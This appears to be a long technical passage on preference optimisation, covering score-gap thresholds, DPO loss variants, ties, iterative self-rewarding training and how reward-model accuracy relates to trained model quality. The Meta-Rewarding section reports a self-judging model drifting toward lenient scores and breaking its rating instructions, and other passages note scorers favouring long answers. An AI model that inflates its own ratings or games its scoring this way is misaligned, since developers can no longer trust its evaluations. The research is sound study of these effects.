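### Why thresholds don't transfer

A threshold that works with one judge or scale can remove the wrong prompts with another. The table applies the main LLM-jp-4 rules to invented scores for the same four responses, with the same response always first.

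| Scorer | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge on a scale of 1 to 10 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | Kept |
| More lenient judge | 10, 9, 9, 9 | Dropped, gap of 1 |
| Stricter judge | 6, 4, 3, 2 | Dropped, best score of 6 |
| First judge, weighted means | 7.6, 7.0, 6.3, 5.8 | Dropped, gap of 1.8 |
| First judge on a scale of 1 to 5 | 4, 4, 3, 3 | Dropped, best score of 4 |

Halving the thresholds would keep the prompt when it is scored on the five-point scale. The lenient and strict judges use the same scale as the first judge, so converting the thresholds to another scale would not work for them.

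A percentile cutoff, such as the widest 40 percent of gaps, adapts to the scale and to how widely a judge spreads its scores. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) uses a training method that reduces the influence of pairs whose gap, as measured by the method, exceeds a cutoff. Placing 99.9 percent of pairs below the cutoff required a value of 0.45 for one dataset and 0.90 for another. But the percentile didn't transfer reliably either. On a third dataset, where gaps were generally small, the 99.9 percent setting made the trained model much worse and caused it to produce repetitive text.

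A percentile cutoff on the score gap keeps the same share of the data however unreliable the labels are. A developer who changes judges can instead have people relabel a few hundred pairs, sort the pairs by gap, and set the minimum gap where the judge's labels match theirs often enough. To get a starting point for the quality floor, the developer can average the new judge's scores on a sample of the policy's ordinary responses.

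## Using the size of the score gap in training

Because standard DPO does not use the size of the score gap, many developers filter out pairs whose scores are close. With several newer losses, developers can keep these pairs and use the gap to influence how far the policy separates the two responses.

In the formulas below, $g$ is the score gap and $d$ is the implicit gap, the policy's implicit reward for the chosen response minus its implicit reward for the rejected one. The standard DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(d)$, keeps falling as $d$ grows, however similar the two responses are. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (Nvidia, 2024) argues that DPO therefore overfits and "unlearns" good responses that were rejected by a small margin.

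### A larger offset for a larger gap

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an amount from the implicit gap that grows with the score gap:

$$\ell_{\text{offset}} = -\log\sigma(d-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha f(g).$$

The function $f$ is increasing, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. With $\alpha = 0$, the loss is standard DPO. The paper's main experiments use $\alpha = 1$ and the logarithm for $f$, so a pair's weight at the first training step is $g/(1+g)$. A gap of 1 gives the usual weight of one half, a gap of 7 gives 0.88 and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.09.

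The low weight for small gaps matters in the paper's first experiment, which trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews. A sentiment classifier gave negative reviews at most 0.5 points and positive ones between 1.5 and 2, so pairs of reviews with the same sentiment differed by at most 0.5 and got less weight than in standard DPO. Some of the benefit may come from reducing the influence of close pairs, which a filter also does.

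Amini and colleagues looked for the models that wrote the most positive reviews for a given amount of drift from the original model. With 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, all of these models were trained with the offset, and with 7,500 pairs, 66 percent were. In a similar test on toxic text, the offset cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while standard DPO barely reduced it. The two methods' results were closer with 10,000 pairs.

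The results were weaker on summaries of Reddit posts, where the offset came from human ratings on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 preferred the offset model's summaries to those of standard DPO between 48 and 62 percent of the time, depending on the sampling temperature, averaging 53.6 percent. The test used 100 posts, so each figure has a typical random error of about 5 points.

### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the certainty that the chosen response is better with a probability $q$:

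$$\ell_{\text{soft}} = -q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d).$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(d)=q$. If $q$ is 0.73, training increases $d$ until it reaches 1, and increasing it further raises the loss.

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to get $q$ from a judge: averaging repeated verdicts, asking for a number directly, or reading the probabilities of the verdict tokens. With a reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap $g$ between two scores into a probability, $q=\sigma(\eta g)$, where the coefficient $\eta$ converts score points into units of reward.

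DPO-PRO also allows for errors in $q$. It moves $q$ by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ in whichever direction raises the loss. When the policy already favors the chosen response and $\rho$ is 0.1, a weak preference with a $q$ of 0.70 falls to 0.56, almost a tie, while a $q$ of 0.95 falls only to 0.88.

Kim and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback and measured how often GPT-4o-mini preferred its responses to the dataset's chosen ones. With clean labels, standard DPO won 43.8 percent of the time and the DPO-PRO versions won 40.3 to 43.2 percent. DPO also led with 30 percent label noise. With 60 percent noise, DPO-PRO led by 1 to 2 points. But at that level the labels mark the wrong response as better on average, so a method can do better just by learning less from them.

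DPO-PRO did better on other measures. With clean labels, two of its three versions beat DPO on a reward model's scores. In a public-health task, the model wrote reward functions for deciding which mothers should get service calls. Every DPO-PRO version beat DPO when these functions were scored against human-designed ones, with or without added noise. An AI judge's verdicts on the same task were mixed.

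### Regressing on the gap

Another approach sets a target for the implicit gap and penalizes the distance from it. Le, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *iREPO*, use the squared distance:

$$\ell_{\text{iREPO}} = \left(d-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2.$$

Here $q$ comes from a panel of small AI rankers. They compare every pair of responses to a prompt, and a Bradley–Terry fit to their votes gives each response a strength. The strongest response becomes the chosen one and the weakest the rejected one. If the strongest is four times as strong as the weakest, $q$ is 0.8 and the target is 1.39.

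In its first round, iREPO used existing UltraFeedback responses, as DPO did. Its average over six benchmarks was 0.6 points higher than DPO's for Phi-2 and 0.7 points higher for Mistral-7B. Without TruthfulQA, which overlaps with UltraFeedback, the lead shrank to 0.2 points for Phi-2 and disappeared for Mistral-7B.

The Nemotron-4 developers called their method reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generalizes it to any measure of distance between $d$ and $\eta g$. This can be half the squared difference, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the preferences that $\eta g$ and $d$ imply. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The KL version has the same gradient as the soft-label loss with $q=\sigma(\eta g)$, and it becomes standard DPO in the limit where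 every score gap is infinite.

### Two pairs under four losses

Suppose the policy's implicit gap is 1 for both a 9-over-8 pair and a 9-over-2 pair. The table uses the logarithmic offset with $\alpha=1$, and $\eta=0.5$ for the soft label and the regression. "Push" is how strongly a training step widens the implicit gap, and a negative push narrows it.

| Loss | Loss, 9 over 8 | Push, 9 over 8 | Loss, 9 over 2 | Push, 9 over 2 |
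|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Offset | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 0.72 |
| Soft label | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Half squared distance | 0.13 | −0.50 | 3.13 | 2.50 |

The soft label sets a target of 0.62 for the 9-over-8 pair, but the policy already gives that preference a probability of 0.73, so training brings the two responses closer together. The offset loss, like standard DPO, keeps pushing the responses apart however far apart they already are, and it pushes harder when the score gap is large.

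For the pair scored 9 and 2, the gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted score gap is about ten times as large with squared distance as with a soft label. A few extreme or mistaken scores can therefore dominate training with squared distance. With soft labels, the size of this gradient can't exceed 1.

### Does the size of the gap help?

Sun and colleagues compared the losses using scores that contained no errors by definition, because they treated Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality. For each of 120,000 prompts, they paired the highest-scoring response with another chosen at random, then trained Llama 3 models on these pairs with each loss. They used the same reward model to evaluate the trained models. The table gives win rates over the starting model on two sets of test prompts.

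| Loss | 8B, chat prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval prompts | 70B, chat prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| RPO, KL distance | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| RPO, squared distance | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

Knowing the exact gap brought no clear benefit. The KL version roughly matched DPO on the smaller model and did slightly worse on the larger one, which had only one training run per method. The squared version was consistently worse.

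Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. Their RDPO loss is the offset loss with the score gap itself in place of the gap's logarithm. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared them with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO came first in three of the six comparisons and second or third in the rest. It beat standard DPO in all six.

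They also give a theoretical reason to expect a gain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is 7 higher than another's loses only about one comparison in 1,100. Distinguishing a lead of 7 from a lead of 9 with win-or-lose labels takes a very large amount of data, while an accurate rating shows the difference directly. In their bounds, the amount of data DPO needs grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and a method that uses accurate ratings avoids this exponential growth.

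The two studies may disagree because their tuning differed. Sun and colleagues chose the best settings for every loss. Viano and colleagues tuned the strength of their offset on one of the three models but kept DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1. An offset makes the policy move further from the reference model, as a smaller $\beta$ does, so tuning DPO's $\beta$ might reduce RDPO's lead.

Relying heavily on the ratings is also risky. Viano and colleagues swapped the two scores in 10 or 30 percent of the pairs while leaving the preference labels unchanged. The results hardly changed with a setting equivalent to $\alpha=1$ but worsened quickly with $\alpha=4$.

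### Ties as training data

Many developers discard tied pairs. As Chen and colleagues note, the Llama 3 team discarded pairs with similar responses, and the Qwen2 team paired the responses that its reward model ranked highest and lowest. But a tie is also informative, since it indicates that the policy's preference between the two responses doesn't need to change.

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with two older models that include ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, a response wins only if its lead exceeds a threshold:

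$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(d-\log\nu), \qquad P(\text{tie})=(\nu^2-1)\,\sigma(d-\log\nu)\,\sigma(-d-\log\nu).$$

The Davidson model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' chances of winning:

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie})=2\nu e^{-d/2}\,P(\text{win}).$$

The number $\nu$ controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues set it to 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson, so that equally good responses tie half the time.

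| Model | Win, tie, loss when $d=0$ | Win, tie, loss when $d=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 50%, 0%, 50% | 88%, 0%, 12% |
| Rao–Kupper | 25%, 50%, 25% | 71%, 25%, 4% |
| Davidson | 25%, 50%, 25% | 53%, 39%, 7% |

The training loss is the negative logarithm of $P(\text{win})$ for a clear pair and of $P(\text{tie})$ for a tied pair. On a tied pair, the update moves $d$ toward zero whether $d$ is positive or negative, whereas standard DPO always pushes the response labeled as the winner further ahead.

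Adding near-ties to the training data lowers quality under standard DPO. With either of the new losses, adding them gave about the same quality as training on clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model.

The policies also became better at recognizing ties. On held-out translation pairs, the implicit rewards of a policy trained with standard DPO on clear pairs identified 33 percent of ties under the Rao–Kupper rule. Training with ties and the Rao–Kupper loss raised this to 72 percent, but lowered the share of clear pairs classified correctly from 87 to 75 percent.

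Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, use the Rao–Kupper formulas with a lower threshold, at which equal responses tie about 24 percent of the time. One of their examples shows why UltraFeedback needs a way to handle ties. Two answers correctly say that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet, and both score 8.5. The one labeled as preferred adds "Confidence: 95%", so standard DPO would teach the policy to favor that phrase even though it didn't raise the score.

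They trained on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with ties making up between 0 and 30 percent. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10.

| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO did better than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but ties can't explain all of this. Its lead on Mistral was largest when the data had no ties, in which case TODO is DPO with a constant offset of 0.5. Replacing clear pairs with ties lowered Mistral's score under both losses.

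Ties looked more useful when people declared them. On human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots, including 17 percent ties in the training pairs raised TODO's preference accuracy from 76.8 to 78.5 percent. On UltraFeedback, where a tie meant that two computed scores were equal, including 20 percent ties lowered accuracy from 77.2 to 76.4 percent. Discarding ties is a reasonable default for cheap AI scores, but it may waste information from expensive human labels.

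### Equal steps must mean equal differences

A loss that uses $g$ treats the step from 2 to 3 as the same improvement as the step from 4 to 5, whereas standard DPO uses only the order of the scores. Suppose people prefer a response rated 3 to one rated 2 in 95 percent of cases, but a 5 to a 4 in only 60 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these preferences correspond to reward gaps of 2.94 and 0.41, so the first step is about seven times as large as the second, although the judge's score gap is 1 in both cases.

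A developer who has people relabel some pairs to set a minimum gap can also compute soft labels from their answers. The soft label for each combination of scores can be the rate at which people agree with the judge, so the scale no longer needs equal steps.

A step in the score must also mean the same thing across prompts, which wasn't true of the raw search scores that Schmidt and colleagues calibrated. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes learning a scale $s(x)$ for each prompt. The loss then uses either $d/s(x)-m$ or $(d-m)/s(x)$, where the margin $m$ depends on the strength of the preference.

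*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) replaces numeric gaps with data on which of two preferences is stronger, even when they concern different prompts. During training, the current implicit gap of the weaker preference becomes the offset for the stronger one. The method still requires someone to supply these comparisons of strength.

### Changing the scale changes the loss

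Converting scores from a 1–5 scale to a 0–100 scale multiplies every gap by 25. This doesn't affect standard DPO, but it can ruin a loss that uses the gap. The table shows the effect on a gap of 2, which becomes 50, if the developer leaves $\eta$ at 0.5 and $\alpha$ at 1.

| Quantity in the loss | Scale of 1 to 5 | Scale of 0 to 100 | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label $\sigma(\eta g)$ | 0.73 | Almost exactly 1 | Reduce $\eta$ to 0.02 |
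| Regression target $\eta g$ | 1 | 25 | Reduce $\eta$ to 0.02 |
| Offset $\alpha g$ | 2 | 50 | Reduce $\alpha$ to 0.04 |
| Offset $\alpha\log g$ | 0.69 | 3.91 | Subtract 3.22 from the offset |

Without the correction, nearly every soft label turns into a hard one, and the method becomes standard DPO. The regression target of 25 requires an extreme change in the policy. With the logarithmic offset, rescaling the scores adds the same constant to every pair's offset, so changing $\alpha$ cannot restore the original loss.

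Even a constant margin may need retuning for a new dataset. SimPO subtracts the same margin from every pair's implicit reward gap, and *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the margin's effect depends on how those gaps are distributed in the dataset.

### Gap size after filtering

Filtering pairs by score gap reduces the variation in gap size that these losses can use. If a developer keeps only pairs with a gap of 2 or 3, the range that did best in the AIR study, the logarithmic offset gives them first-step weights of 0.67 and 0.75, so it treats all the remaining pairs nearly alike. A filter that sets only a minimum gap leaves more variation, but it still removes the close pairs, for which a soft label differs most from a hard one.

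There is little direct evidence on whether a gap-based loss still helps after filtering. Guo and colleagues tested the offset loss on UltraFeedback pairs without ties, which is a very light filter. Its preference accuracy was 76.8 percent, compared with 76.4 for standard DPO, and its MT-Bench score was 5.95, compared with 5.94. None of the studies above compared a gap-based loss with standard DPO both before and after a stricter filter, with $\beta$ tuned separately for each combination. Until someone does, a developer with plenty of pairs has little reason to replace a filter and standard DPO with a loss that also needs a well-calibrated scale. There is more reason to use the gap when pairs are scarce, since the offset's clearest gains came from the smaller datasets.

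## Repeated rounds of scoring and training

Preference pairs go out of date as training changes the policy. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that more training on a fixed dataset produces a worse policy than training on newly collected responses. Iterative preference tuning therefore repeats the whole pipeline. In each round, the current policy generates several responses to every prompt, a scorer rates them, and DPO trains the policy on the best and worst. The new policy starts the next round and usually becomes the reference model.

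Changing the reference model resets the implicit rewards to zero, so every pair again starts with the same weight. The penalty for moving away from the reference also resets, so the policy can drift further over several rounds than it could in one.

Biases in the scorer can build up in the same way. When Chen, Liu and colleagues used a model's own implicit rewards as scores, the chosen response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. Training on such pairs makes the next round's candidates longer. After the researchers subtracted a length penalty from each score, the chosen response was on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected one.

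### How the scores move

Suppose a judge rates eight responses to the same prompt in round 1 and eight new ones in round 3, after the policy has improved. The scores are invented for illustration.

| | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Tied pairs | 3 | 13 |
| Pairs with a gap of 1 | 12 | 15 |
| Pairs with a gap of 2 or more | 13 | 0 |

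Dropping only ties leaves 25 usable pairs in round 1 and 15 in round 3. Requiring a score gap of at least 2 leaves 13 pairs in round 1 and none in round 3. Pairing the best response with the worst still produces a pair in round 3, but the developer has to pick the chosen response at random from five tied for best and the rejected one from three tied for worst.

The remaining labels are also less reliable. Suppose the judge gives unrounded scores, each with a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. It then orders two responses correctly 99.8 percent of the time if their true scores differ by 2, but only 66 percent of the time if they differ by 0.3.

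Scores can rise because the responses improve or because the judge becomes more lenient. Leniency is a particular risk when the policy judges its own responses, since each round of training also changes the judge.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B as both policy and judge. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, then ran two rounds of DPO. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and rated each response three times. They used the average ratings to choose each preference pair and left out ties.

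The judging prompt adds one point for each of these criteria:

1. The response is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete or partly off-topic.
2. It addresses a substantial part of the question without fully resolving it.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question usefully, even if it reads like a blog post or search result.
4. It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and it is direct, comprehensive and well organized, with at most slight room for improvement.
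5. It fits the question perfectly, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing superfluous.

The judge then writes a justification of up to 100 words and gives the total score. Each criterion largely assumes that the earlier ones are met, so responses tend to earn the points in order. Once a policy's responses reliably earn the first four points, only the vague fifth criterion can distinguish between them.

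Yuan and colleagues compared this prompt with an earlier one that described five similar levels as multiple-choice options, testing the model before training it on any judging examples. Its ratings agreed with human rankings on 65.1 percent of pairs with the additive prompt and 26.6 percent with the multiple-choice one. The rank correlation with human rankings was 0.25 with the additive prompt and −0.18 with the multiple-choice one, so ties can't explain the whole difference. They think the additive form helps the model break the task into parts. This was one model from 2023, and current judges may depend much less on the format.

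| Model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Average answer length | MT-Bench | Agreement with human rankings | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 9.9% | 1,092 | 6.78 | 78.7% | 60.3 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 7.01 | 80.4% | 59.3 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 7.25 | 81.7% | 57.7 |

The model improved as a judge even though DPO added no new judging examples. But its answers more than doubled in length, which probably accounts for part of the gain in the raw win rate. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell slightly.

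Without the judging examples at the start, the same number of prompts yielded far fewer pairs, with 541 in the first round and 429 in the second, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main experiment. Ratings were usually 4, and some didn't follow the required format. Yuan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on top-rated responses instead of training on pairs, but adding 11,254 responses with a perfect score to the fine-tuning data did not improve the model.

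### Drift toward the maximum

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to train the judge along with the policy. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven responses to each prompt and rated each one 11 times with the additive prompt. In the first two of four rounds, it also acted as a "meta-judge", comparing its own ratings of the same response. DPO then trained it to produce ratings like the winning ones.

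This training made the judge much more lenient. Its mean score on the same set of responses from the original model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds. The likely cause is the meta-judge, which chose the higher of two differing ratings 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second. Against its instructions, the judge also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, which preserved some distinctions near the top of the scale.

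The judge could still order responses despite the drift. GPT-4 agreed with 55.8 percent of the best-and-worst pairs that the original model picked and 64.5 percent of those picked after four rounds. But a fixed quality floor would let more and more responses through as scores drifted upward. A developer can tell how far to raise the floor by rescoring a fixed set of old responses in every round, as in this experiment.

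The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent. Without judge training, it reached 35.5 percent. The two versions were 0.6 points apart after three rounds, so most of the final 3.9-point gap comes from the last round.

### Choosing the shorter of two good responses

The same experiment used a rule to keep responses from growing longer each round. It treats all responses with nearly the highest score as equally good and chooses the shortest. With $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ as the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, a response belongs to this top group if its score is at least

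$$(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}.$$

The rejected response is the longest one in a bottom group of the same width. If the scores run from 3.9 to 4.9 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the top group starts at 4.5 and the bottom group ends at 4.3. A 150-word response that scores 4.5 then becomes the chosen response instead of a 300-word one that scores 4.9. Setting $\rho$ to 0 restores the usual rule of choosing the highest-scoring response and rejecting the lowest-scoring one.

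The researchers raised $\rho$ from 0 in the first round to 0.4 in the fourth. In the version without judge training, using 0.3 instead of 0 in the fourth round shortened the average answer from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. The length-controlled win rate rose from 34.7 to 35.8 percent, while the raw win rate fell from 36.1 to 32.0 percent. The rule suits late rounds because tiny differences between top scores are weak evidence of quality.

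### Pairs from different rounds

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama-3.1-8B and used GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge to score the chosen and rejected responses. Over the four rounds, the average gap between the scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two responses became more similar. They argue that this makes the DPO gradient vanish, because raising the probability of one response and lowering that of a near-copy almost cancel out.

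The self-rewarding model's length-controlled win rate still rose from 17.5 to 19.9 percent in the last round, although its Arena-Hard score fell slightly. GPT-4o-mini also used the five-point additive scale, so some of the shrinkage may reflect a ceiling in its scores.

Their remedy takes the two responses from different versions of the model:

1. The current model and the original model each write seven responses, and the current model scores all 14.
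2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one, and the worst of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. If its best one scores higher than the chosen response, it takes that response's place.
4. DPO then trains the current model on the upgraded pairs, and the result starts the next round.

The table gives each method's best result from any round. All three trained versions used four DPO runs.

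| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 8.7% | 6.3 |
| Self-rewarding | 19.9% | 9.4 |
| With rejected responses from the original model | 25.7% | 13.4 |
| With the future model as well | 27.9% | 14.6 |

Most of the gain came from the older rejected responses. Part of the gain may come from having more candidates, since the full method generated and scored about 50 percent more responses than self-rewarding. The gain was smaller for Llama-3.1-70B, at 3.1 points on AlpacaEval 2.

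SPIN instead keeps the chosen response fixed by always preferring the dataset's answer to the model's own. It raised the win rate only from 8.7 to 8.9 percent.

Old rejected responses could become less useful in longer runs, as the policy stops making the mistakes they contain. Wang and colleagues ran only two rounds of the full method. *DRIFT* (2025) takes its rejected responses from conversations in which real users were dissatisfied, a source that can be renewed.

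Late rounds can also fail for reasons other than the scores. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), ordinary iterative DPO reached a win rate of 28.7 percent in the second round but fell to 23.4 percent in the third. Using an average of the earlier models as the reference model gave 31.6 percent in the third round, and an average with learned weights gave 38.8 percent.

### Finer scales, comparisons and outside scorers

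*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes its frequent ties to its five-point scale and suggests a more detailed scale or direct comparisons, but doesn't test either. A finer scale would leave more untied pairs, but the accuracy of the extra labels is doubtful, since the extra levels that Girrbach and colleagues tested broke ties barely better than chance on average. Averaging many ratings, as the Meta-Rewarding experiment did, is a safer way to get finer scores because it also reduces random error.

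Comparisons don't have a maximum score, but judges often change their verdict on close pairs when the order of the two responses is swapped. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports a very small test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 307 of 382 pairs. After one round of DPO on 89 of these pairs, the new model won 18 held-out comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4. This is encouraging for a first round, but it doesn't show how many pairs would still get consistent verdicts in later rounds.

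An outside scorer whose weights stay fixed can't become more lenient, though its scores can still cluster as the responses improve. Evidence is mixed on whether it trains a better policy than self-judging does. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-judging with AutoJ, a separate judge model, the 13-billion-parameter version clearly improved the results, but the 6-billion-parameter version made little difference. In the first round of the Meta-Rewarding experiment, training on pairs from the reward model Starling-RM-34B gave a win rate of 24.6 percent, compared with 27.9 percent for self-judging. The researchers suspect that Starling gives higher scores to long responses.

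Self-judging looks weakest on problems that a model has mostly mastered. On such GSM8K problems, *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) found a correlation of −0.20 between the rankings of a 1.7-billion-parameter model judging itself and those of a 30-billion-parameter judge. During DPO, the implicit reward gap stayed near zero on the self-judged pairs but grew steadily on the larger judge's pairs. This growth shows that the policy could learn the larger judge's labels, but it doesn't show that those labels were better.

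### Rewriting the criteria during training

A developer can also replace criteria that have become too easy to separate the responses. The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts. For each request, the model wrote eight scripts and a judge scored them against a rubric. If all eight got full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 could replace that criterion with one aimed at a remaining difference between the scripts. It replaced up to three criteria at a time, and the judge rescored the same scripts before the model learned from them. Criteria that every script failed stayed, since they could mark a real weakness.

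In one case, every script covered the elements the user had asked for. When the scripts were scored on a new criterion, whether the ending explained the earlier clues, their scores differed again. Across all replacements, 78 percent restored some difference between the scripts. Some of the new criteria had left room for improvement and came up again unchanged in the second pass through the data. By then, about a quarter of these were too easy.

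| Training rubric | Average script quality |
|---|---|
| No training | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| New criteria that reward a good quality | 74.0 |
| New criteria that penalize an observed flaw | 75.8 |

GPT-5.4 also graded the final scripts and might have favored criteria it had written, but it wrote the fixed rubrics too. In blind comparisons of 60 pairs, human raters preferred the flaw-based version in 38 and the fixed one in 13. But rewriting criteria doesn't always help. Two earlier methods that changed criteria more freely scored 1.2 and 1.6 points below their fixed counterparts. Tian and colleagues say this is because such methods can discard criteria that still work.

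*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) goes further by training a rubric writer to produce new yes-or-no criteria for every set of responses. For each criterion, the writer receives a reward of $\bar v(1-\bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the share of responses that meet it. The reward is zero if all or none do and highest if half do. A criterion that splits responses by an irrelevant feature would receive just as much, so the writer is also rewarded for correctly ranking a separate set of responses whose order is known. On all four benchmarks, the policy trained with the second round's updated rubric writer outperformed the one trained with the first round's writer.

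In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) train the rubric writer partly by rewarding it for criteria that make a judge score the current policy's response above one from 20 to 100 training steps earlier. This reward needs no human labels, but it assumes that later responses are better. If the policy has only become wordier, the rubric writer could learn to reward wordiness.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) shows how the criteria can change for one rectangle problem. At step 50, they mostly concerned the outcome. By step 350, they included the equations a correct solution should contain, such as $A = 24x - x^2$, which made partial credit easier to judge.

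There is much less evidence from DPO. *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had a policy revise a written rubric between rounds, but the rubric only appeared alongside the prompt during training and didn't change the preference pairs or their labels. Compared with another round under the old rubric, the revision raised the MT-Bench score by 0.41 and left the Arena-Hard score almost unchanged. The policy had seen feedback on some of the test questions when it revised the rubric. To test whether revised rubrics produce better preference pairs, a developer would have to rescore each round's responses with both the old and new rubrics and train a policy on each resulting set of pairs.

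Changing the criteria also makes progress harder to measure. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues warn that a higher score may reflect a different standard instead of a better model. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by grading every final model on 12 measures that stayed fixed while the training criteria changed.

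## Why a more accurate scorer can train a worse model

Developers usually compare scorers by preference accuracy, because measuring it doesn't require training a model. But several experiments have found only a weak link between a scorer's accuracy and the quality of the model it trains, and some have found a negative one, even though a scorer that orders more responses correctly gives fewer pairs the wrong label.

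### A judge beats a more accurate reward model

In the AIR study, He and colleagues compared two scorers. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 was then the top reward model on RewardBench, with 94.3 percent, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted as a judge, scored 84.0 percent. Each scored four responses to every instruction. He and colleagues then used standard DPO to train one policy on each scorer's preference pairs. The policy trained on the judge's pairs did better on all six benchmarks, by 1.4 points on average.

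They suggest that RewardBench undervalues prompted judges, and that predicting the next token captures overall quality better than a reward model's single output does. The experiment compared only one scorer of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of the kind of scorer from the effects of its size, training data or scoring scale. The judge gave whole-number scores from 0 to 9, so ties may also have kept some close pairs out of the training set built from its scores.

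The result doesn't always hold. In the RLCF experiments, scores from a closely related Skywork model trained a better chat model than a prompted judge's overall scores did. But a larger DPO experiment also casts doubt on RewardBench. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each ranked the responses. Each reward model's top-ranked response became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for all nine. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models and three others that hadn't had this training.

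The table gives each trained model's rating from these votes, with a margin of error of about 10 points. It also gives the reward model's accuracy on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correct answers | Rating of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
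| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, brought no improvement. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. Because Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, this suggests that differences near the top of the ranking are a poor guide to the ratings, but not that RewardBench can't tell a good scorer from a bad one.

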